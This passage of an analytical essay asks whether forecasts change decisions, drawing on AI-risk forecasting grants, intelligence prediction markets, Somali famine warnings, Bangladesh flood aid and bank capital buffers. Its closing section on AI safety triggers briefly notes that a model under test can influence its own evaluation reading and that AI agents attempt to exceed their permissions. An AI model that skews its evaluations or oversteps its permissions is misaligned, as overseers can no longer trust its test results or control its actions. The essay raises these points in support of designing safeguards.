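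The total spent on forecasting is uncertain, partly because people disagree about what counts. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, replied that it had not received the millions Abramovitch attributed to it, and Abramovitch agreed to correct the post. Another commenter estimated that AI-related funds spend perhaps $10 million a year on it, and thought even this figure must include projects such as METR's.

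The Swift Centre's executive director, a former UK Treasury official, argues that forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of questions that nobody in government has asked, while senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. If advice for a minister includes a raw percentage, the director says, the minister's office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. The director also recalls ministers who could not read a graph properly.

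The director still thinks probabilities are useful, but earlier in the process. Two advisers who both call an event "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and can work out why before they advise the minister. Similarly, when a grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge investigated a grant to a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a side effect of a process whose main benefits were better questions and clearer disagreements.

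This is plausible, but it makes the benefit harder to check, because nobody can score a discussion the way they can a forecast. The director also has a financial interest in the argument, since the Swift Centre earns most of its income from helping organisations use forecasts. That interest matters little for the first-hand account of what happens to percentages in the Treasury, but more for the claim that funders should have paid for training instead of research and platforms.

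### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied to Abramovitch's post and disclosed his interest. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had for it, but made three arguments in its defence.

One defence of forecasting is that much of its influence is confidential. Another is that critics should compare it with research that anyone can use, such as Our World in Data's statistics or think tanks' policy papers, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. This comparison is fairer than one with malaria nets, and it partly answers the point about where the money goes, because people seldom pay for information they can read for free. But it does not show that forecasting is good value, and Rosenberg himself is disappointed by most attempts to evaluate think tanks.

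He also points out that governments and philanthropists spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a small fraction of that on better forecasts seems reasonable. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, made $15.9 million in grants from its Forecasting Fund in 2025, according to a commenter. The case for such funding depends heavily on how often anyone acts on the forecasts. If the grants informed $1 billion of other spending, they would pay for themselves by making that spending 1.6 percent more effective. If decision-makers acted on the forecasts for only a twentieth of that money, the forecasts would have to make that portion about 32 percent more effective.

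Rosenberg's third argument is that forecasts conditional on a policy, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of cyberattacks, are often the most helpful to decision-makers, and that prediction markets are bad at producing them. The reasoning is sound, but Rosenberg also says that fitting such forecasts to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's unsolved problems, and the best public examples of forecasts influencing decisions involve simpler ones.

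### A call for better benchmarks

Rosenberg's clearest public example is a funder's decision. In late 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and forecasters debated catastrophic risks. Participants predicted that AI models would soon master most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks was not a crux for people who disagreed about AI's effects. In November 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked researchers to propose better benchmarks for AI agents. Rosenberg says that the institute was told its findings contributed to this decision, and that the call for proposals cites the tournament.

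Coefficient Giving does cite the tournament, but as an example of how debate rarely leads to agreement when people start with different intuitions and have little evidence. Its criticism of existing benchmarks comes from looking at the tasks, which a funder could do without a forecast. Many of the tasks are simple, such as finding a piece of information on the web, so a perfect score would not necessarily show how close an agent was to doing anything more consequential.

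According to the summary *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, a poor score on the new benchmarks should lead an expert who fears an imminent catastrophe to worry less for the time being. The funder was therefore asking for benchmarks that could change the minds of people who disagreed, which the tournament's finding about cruxes had suggested the old ones could not do. In a companion call, Coefficient Giving named the tournament as a model for collecting expert forecasts and said it was especially interested in conditional forecasts.

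The tournament clearly contributed to Coefficient Giving's thinking, and the timing of the call is consistent with that influence. But there is no public evidence on whether Coefficient Giving would have issued the call anyway. Interest in testing AI was growing quickly in 2023, and the weaknesses of the old benchmarks were reason enough to look for new ones.

The example shows that a forecast can be useful without being very accurate. Rosenberg acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but an underestimate would have done no harm here, because faster progress would only have made new benchmarks more urgent.

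One grant gave Princeton University about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark. A critic objected that the professor leading the project also develops AI agents, so the money might help make such agents more capable. The funder later issued another call under the heading *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, so the first round had not solved the problem.

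### Refugee forecasts in the Czech Republic

*Forecasting in the Czech public administration*, a report by people who ran a forecasting project for Czech officials, gives a second public example, this one from a government. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the project's forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would arrive, and the team turned the forecast into two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 refugees. The team included these in a joint study with the research company PAQ Research on how to integrate the refugees. Several ministries then used the study to design housing, education and employment programmes.

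The forecast reached the ministries as part of a study they could use directly, and the number of refugees clearly affected how many homes and school places to provide. This is the forecasters' own account, and it does not show how the programmes would have differed without the forecast. But they also report their failures, which makes the account more credible. Even when officials had chosen a topic that would help their work, they usually had too little incentive to act on the prediction. The report recommends including forecasts in analysis that officials have already commissioned, until officials start asking for forecasts themselves.

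### The American intelligence market

The US government has made a much larger effort. Between 2008 and 2018, two of its research agencies launched a dozen forecasting projects, according to Lawfare. One of the agencies, IARPA, works for the intelligence services. In 2010 it helped set up a prediction market on their classified network, where staff bet points instead of money on world events.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examined why the market had so little effect. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, but one interviewee thought that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, or one or two a year.

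The market also had no agency committed to running it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the intelligence services as a whole, took responsibility for it at first but then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not to run a finished system, and the funding expired in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting competition. They sorted the interviewees' explanations into five groups, and each interviewee could give more than one explanation.

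| Obstacle to using the forecasts | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive, or no office was responsible | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The system was hard to use or took too much time | 8% |
| People distrusted methods they could not follow | 8% |

The top three, at 15, 14 and 12 people, are too close to rank, but all three are well ahead of the bottom two. The researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects. Most of the classification is also based on answers to a question about how to make future projects permanent, which is likely to lead people to suggest organisational fixes. They might have said something else if asked whether the forecasts deserved to survive.

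Several interviewees raised that doubt. One said that forecasting tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", and another said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20 or 40 percent. The difference would have mattered to an official who would act at 30 percent, but the market's organisers would first have had to identify such an official.

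Even the market's accuracy is in dispute. Samotin and colleagues rely on a 2018 comparison in which it did better than traditional intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that comparison, argues that intelligence failures are so expensive that even small improvements in accuracy would justify spending millions. This spending is justified only if better forecasts lead to different choices.

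Michael Story, who founded the Swift Centre, thinks blaming bureaucracy is partly self-serving. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*, he writes that he nearly always advises against both, even when leaders are keen. To keep players interested, a market needs simple questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, but leaders want to know what to do about North Korea. Story adds that a market cannot reveal a risk nobody has thought to ask about, and that it normally costs at least six figures.

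The two explanations overlap more than Story suggests, because officials have little reason to champion forecasts that do not help them make decisions. Both also suggest that the organisers made a design mistake by building the market before finding an office that would use its forecasts. Most interviewees thought analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. This requirement would increase citations, but some interviewees feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

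### The British market and RAND's platform

The British government launched an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts, as The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that worked with Cosmic Bazaar.

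The government still wanted such a service in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a company to supply and manage a crowd-forecasting platform. The Swift Centre's director says the tournament has since closed. There appears to be no official explanation or published evaluation, so it is unclear whether officials found the forecasts unhelpful, could not agree on a supplier or ran out of money.

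INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has also ended. In May 2025, RAND wanted to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND now keeps a permanent public archive of the forecasters' accuracy rankings and of 298 scored questions, out of 409 that the programme and its predecessors published. The archive shows who forecast well but not which decisions the forecasts informed.

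Coefficient Giving has also closed its Forecasting Fund, a decision it announced in February 2026. It says it will continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Its staff also predict the outcomes of their own grants to test and improve their judgement, so the closure does not mean that Coefficient Giving has rejected forecasting altogether. One commenter on Abramovitch's post thought the closure would make the remaining forecasting grants more useful, because they would have to meet the same standards as other grants in each fund.

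### How much confidential influence should count

Rosenberg says his institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials. The Swift Centre's director reports work for leading AI companies and for a British minister's team. This work probably took place, since inventing it would seriously endanger their reputations, but a forecast can inform a policy without changing it.

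An invented example shows how much an outsider should learn from an organisation's claim that its forecasts have influence. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the forecasts have changed an important decision. The organisation would claim influence 90 percent of the time if they had, and 60 percent of the time if they had not, because it would still have held meetings and received thanks. Hearing the claim should raise the outsider's estimate only to 39 percent. Suppose instead that an independent reviewer read the files, and would confirm a real change 80 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. The reviewer's confirmation would raise the estimate from 30 to 77 percent.

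Rosenberg says that the institute mainly shows the details to its funders, who can judge better than outsiders but have a reason to think well of projects they paid for. Confidentiality also hides failures, so a few real successes could be accompanied by many briefings that nobody used. Influence can also be harmful. If forecasters underestimate AI progress, a company that trusts them may start work on its safeguards too late.

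A short record would solve much of this problem. The decision owner should keep it, because the forecaster benefits from a favourable account. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical record for the benchmark decision.

| When to write it | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the forecast | What the owner would do without it | Fund no new benchmarks this year |
| Before seeing the forecast | What result would change that | Forecasters expect models to master most current benchmarks within five years |
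| On the day of the decision | The choice and all the reasons for it | Issue a call, because of the forecast and the simplicity of current tasks |
| Two years later | What happened | Whether experts changed their minds after seeing scores on the new benchmarks |

The first two entries matter most, because people find it hard to remember afterwards what they would have done. The owner could give a sealed copy to an independent reviewer, who would check a random sample of projects instead of the ones the forecaster prefers. The reviewer could then publish how many forecasts the organisation delivered, how many the owners considered and how many changed a choice, without naming the owners.

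A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. One researcher who commented on Abramovitch's post and uses data from the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning a trial of how forecasts affect decisions. If a trial randomly gives forecasts to some decision owners and not others, a difference in their choices is good evidence that the forecasts caused it. Participants would still need to record which outcome each choice was meant to achieve, because a trial can show that forecasts change decisions without showing that they improve them.

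## Warning systems in famine relief, flood aid and banking

Famine relief, flood aid and banking have longer records of warnings than AI does, and they differ in how firmly a warning is tied to a response. Before the 2011 famine in Somalia, forecasters published many warnings, but donors had not agreed how they would respond. In Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations chose a flood forecast as the trigger for aid and set aside the money in advance. International banking rules fall in between, because they recommend a response to each reading but let national authorities choose a different one.

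### Famine warnings in Somalia

FEWS NET, which the US government funds, and FSNAU, a UN unit, monitored the food supply in Somalia. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from them in the year before the famine. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) traces the warnings back to August 2010, and FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) dates a specific warning of famine to March 2011.

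| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET predicts poor rains |
| February 2011 | FEWS NET warns that poor rains from April to June could cause a severe crisis |
| March 2011 | Forecasters warn specifically of famine |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions; its appeal for Somalia has received $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | The appeal has received $625 million |

Donors gave more in the month after the famine declaration in Somalia than in the seven months before it. By then tens of thousands of people had probably died. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) cites an estimate of 258,000 deaths from the whole famine.

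Nobody was responsible for deciding whether to act early. Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning services, and found that local staff often emailed warnings to headquarters without knowing who was supposed to decide. Some agencies kept no record of whether anyone had made a decision. Each donor could also reason that its own money would not prevent a famine unless others gave too.

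Early action would have been worth the risk of a false alarm, at least in neighbouring countries for which Bailey gives figures. In Kenya's Wajir district, responding early to a drought would cost about $85 million and an emergency response about $257 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it saves money on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above 33 percent (85 / 257). In southern Ethiopia, where the costs are $209 million and $1,614 million, the threshold is 13 percent. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the lives saved.

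The officials who approved grants faced different losses. Bailey found that an official could damage their career by funding a response to a crisis that never came, but would seldom be blamed for funding one late. If only needless spending brings blame, the official's personal action threshold is close to 100 percent, so they will wait until the crisis is almost certain. In Somalia, that meant waiting for the declaration of famine.

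Politics made the delay worse. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the areas where famine struck, and Western governments wanted to keep it from getting aid. Under American law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region had fallen by half between 2008 and 2011. Aid agencies did not increase their appeal as the warnings grew worse, because they thought donors would not pay.

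Bailey considers politics the most important cause. That is convincing for Somalia, but donors also responded late to the same drought in Kenya and Ethiopia, and to the 2005 food crisis in Niger. The officials' incentives better explain this wider pattern.

Seal and Bailey suggest releasing money automatically when a warning reaches an agreed level. This would have helped in Somalia, but they think a timely response also needs agencies in the area, permission to reach people, enough staff and supplies, and legal protection. The UN's World Food Programme, the main food agency, had withdrawn from the region in January 2010 and al Shabaab then banned it from returning, so it could not have used the money there.

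*Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* estimates 79,600 excess deaths in 2017–2019 and 71,100 in 2022–2024. Each total is less than a third of the estimate for 2011, but the droughts and the political conditions differed, so earlier action may not be the reason for the decline.

### Flood money agreed in advance

The UN's pilot in Bangladesh decided in advance most of what donors had left undecided in Somalia. United Nations (2020) lists the three parts of such a scheme: a forecast, money that a trigger releases, and an agreed plan for spending it. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the plan for the pilot, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), on 26 June 2020, eight days before it was needed.

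The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data describes the trigger's two steps. On 4 July, an international forecasting model showed a greater than 50 percent chance of severe flooding in the target areas between 14 and 16 July. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, then released $5.2 million so agencies could prepare. Less than a week later, the Bangladeshi government forecast that the river would cross the official danger level, and agencies began to distribute aid.

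CERF released the money within hours, and its partners helped about 220,000 people within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. As part of the aid, the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 very poor households. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that this money arrived 100 days earlier than help did after the 2019 floods.

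Some delays remained even with the money ready. Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response* reports that the pilot reached 321,715 people, compared with the 390,000 planned. One lesson was to store supplies near the river beforehand. Mobile payments take much less time to deliver than physical items, so each needs its own lead time.

The Centre for Disaster Protection evaluated the cash payments with help from the University of Oxford and the UN agencies involved. The Center for Global Development summarises the main result as "speed is crucial". The evaluation is useful evidence that early cash helps when a flood comes. But the 2020 flood was real and very large, so studying it cannot show how often the trigger would give a false alarm.

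The design allows for quite a few false alarms. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a flood follows a 51 percent forecast only about half the time, so nearly half of the first-step activations could be false alarms if most came from forecasts just above the cut-off. The second step limits the cost of these, because agencies would have prepared but not yet handed out aid. Even if both forecasts were wrong, the cash payments would total only about $1.2 million, and each would buy a family two weeks of food. The main loss would be that the fund had less to spend on another emergency.

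This low cost makes it reasonable to release the money automatically, but it also makes the pilot an easier test than Somalia. The $5.2 million was about one-sixtieth of what donors had given to the Somali appeal by the day of the declaration, and the government of Bangladesh was a partner in the work. The Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024) reports that the UN used the approach there again in July 2024, releasing $6.2 million. It is less clear whether donors would agree to release hundreds of millions of dollars in a war zone based on a forecast.

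### A guide that bank regulators may overrule

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up while lending is growing too fast so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a downturn. An authority in each country sets the buffer between 0 and 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

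Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) provides a formula as a starting point. The authority divides all private debt by the country's GDP, then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the recommended buffer is zero, and if it is above 10, the buffer is 2.5 percent. In between,

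buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2).

The committee's figures for the United Kingdom show what the guide would have recommended before and during the crisis.

| Quarter | Gap in percentage points | Recommended buffer |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2004 | 0.9 | 0% |
| July–September 2004 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| January–March 2006 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| July–September 2006 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| July–September 2007, when the crisis began | 14.0 | 2.5% |
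| January–March 2009 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have given British regulators three years' warning, which is enough because banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. But it would also have recommended the full buffer in early 2009, when banks needed regulators to let them use that capital. The committee therefore tells authorities to use other evidence when deciding whether to lower the buffer. Unlike an increase, a cut takes effect immediately.

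The committee chose the 2 and 10 point thresholds by examining past banking crises. In 19 of the 24 crises in its data, the average gap was above 2 points in the year before the crisis. This probably overstates how well the guide would predict new crises, because the committee tested the thresholds on the same events it used to choose them. In Germany, the guide would have wrongly called for extra capital in the late 1990s, when no full crisis followed, and failed to call for it before 2007, when German banks got into trouble through their business abroad.

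A false alarm here makes banks hold capital they turn out not to need. At the highest setting, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold an extra €2.5 billion of capital. Economists disagree about how much this requirement reduces lending, but the authority can reverse it at any time.

*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) examined how authorities in the EU, Norway and Iceland set countercyclical capital buffers for banks from 2015 to 2023. It found no significant relationship between the buffers and the official buffer guide, and the credit data behind the guide explained only about 5 percent of the variation in buffers. But the recommended buffer was zero in at least three-quarters of the observations, so authorities seldom had to decide whether to follow a recommended increase.

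Authorities had good reasons to use their own judgement. The committee had told them not to follow the guide mechanically, and a boom can distort the guide by raising the trend. In 2001 British private debt of 113 percent of GDP was close to the trend, but by mid-2009 the trend had risen to 150 percent. After a boom, debt can therefore fall far below the trend and still be high by earlier standards.

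The COVID-19 pandemic then threatened banks even though no lending boom had preceded it, and most countries had little or no buffer to release. Germany had announced a buffer of 0.25 percent in 2019 but cancelled it in March 2020 before it took effect.

Many authorities have since decided to keep a buffer in normal times, regardless of the gap. By the end of March 2026, 17 European countries had adopted this approach, according to the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. Döme and Sigmund found that countries with such a policy set buffers about 1 percentage point higher than others. They also found weak evidence that buffers tended to be higher where banks did not pay for their own supervision. Even weak evidence of this kind is a reason to ask who funds whoever is responsible for a decision.

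Following the guide might have helped before 2008. Döme and Sigmund estimate that it would have given EU banks up to €287 billion in extra capital by the end of 2006, compared with the roughly €240 billion governments later spent on rescuing financial institutions. The €287 billion is an upper limit because it assumes banks would not have met the requirement with capital they already had. Some of the capital would also have been in the wrong place, since the guide recommended no buffer for lending in Germany.

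### What carries over to AI

| | Somalia | Bangladesh | Bank buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Many donors and agencies, with nobody responsible for the whole | The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, in advance | One authority in each country |
| Committed in advance | Neither money nor action | Money and a plan | Legal authority and a recommended level |
| Cost of a false alarm | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and blame for officials | Preparation, and cash that still helps poor families | Extra capital for banks, and perhaps less lending |

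In the Bangladesh pilot, a cheap precaution starts automatically and the more expensive step comes later. This approach would also suit AI companies. They should also fund their responses in advance, as the pilot does, by setting aside staff and computing power for each step, since a trigger is of little use if nobody is free to respond.

Executives at AI companies probably fear blame much as officials did in the Somali case. An executive who delays a model may never be able to prove that the delay prevented an attack, but everyone can see the lost sales. A company could reduce the resulting bias against delay by agreeing in advance that a delay is correct if the reading has reached the trigger, even if the model later turns out to be safe.

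Bank regulators' decision to keep a buffer in normal times may offer the most useful lesson. An indicator can warn only of the kind of trouble it measures, as OpenAI also learned from the Hugging Face incident. Some safeguards, such as protection against the theft of model weights, should therefore be in place whatever the tests show. Keeping safeguards in place permanently is a continuing expense, so this approach suits those that are fairly cheap and slow to install.

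Other features of these systems are much harder to copy. Bangladesh floods every year, and the Basel Committee had decades of banking crises to study. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes to base a threshold on. AI abilities can also change faster than the thresholds. Britain's credit gap took two years to rise from just above 2 points to 10. If AI models' hacking abilities kept doubling every four months, as British ministers reported in April 2026, they would grow 64-fold in two years.

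People react to an indicator that restricts them, whereas a river does not react to a flood forecast. The Basel Committee counted lending from all sources partly so that lenders could not escape the measure by moving loans outside the banks. With AI, both the developer and the model under test can influence the reading. Some mistakes are also harder to correct with AI, because a company cannot recall published model weights, while a regulator can lower a capital buffer in a day.

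Developers could compensate for the missing record by calibrating triggers on smaller, more frequent failures, such as attempts by AI agents to exceed their permissions. They could check whether a test score predicts how often these failures happen in ordinary use, and revise the trigger if it does not. But a trigger that works for small failures may still miss a catastrophe with a different cause, just as a guide that tracked lending inside Germany missed the losses German banks made abroad.
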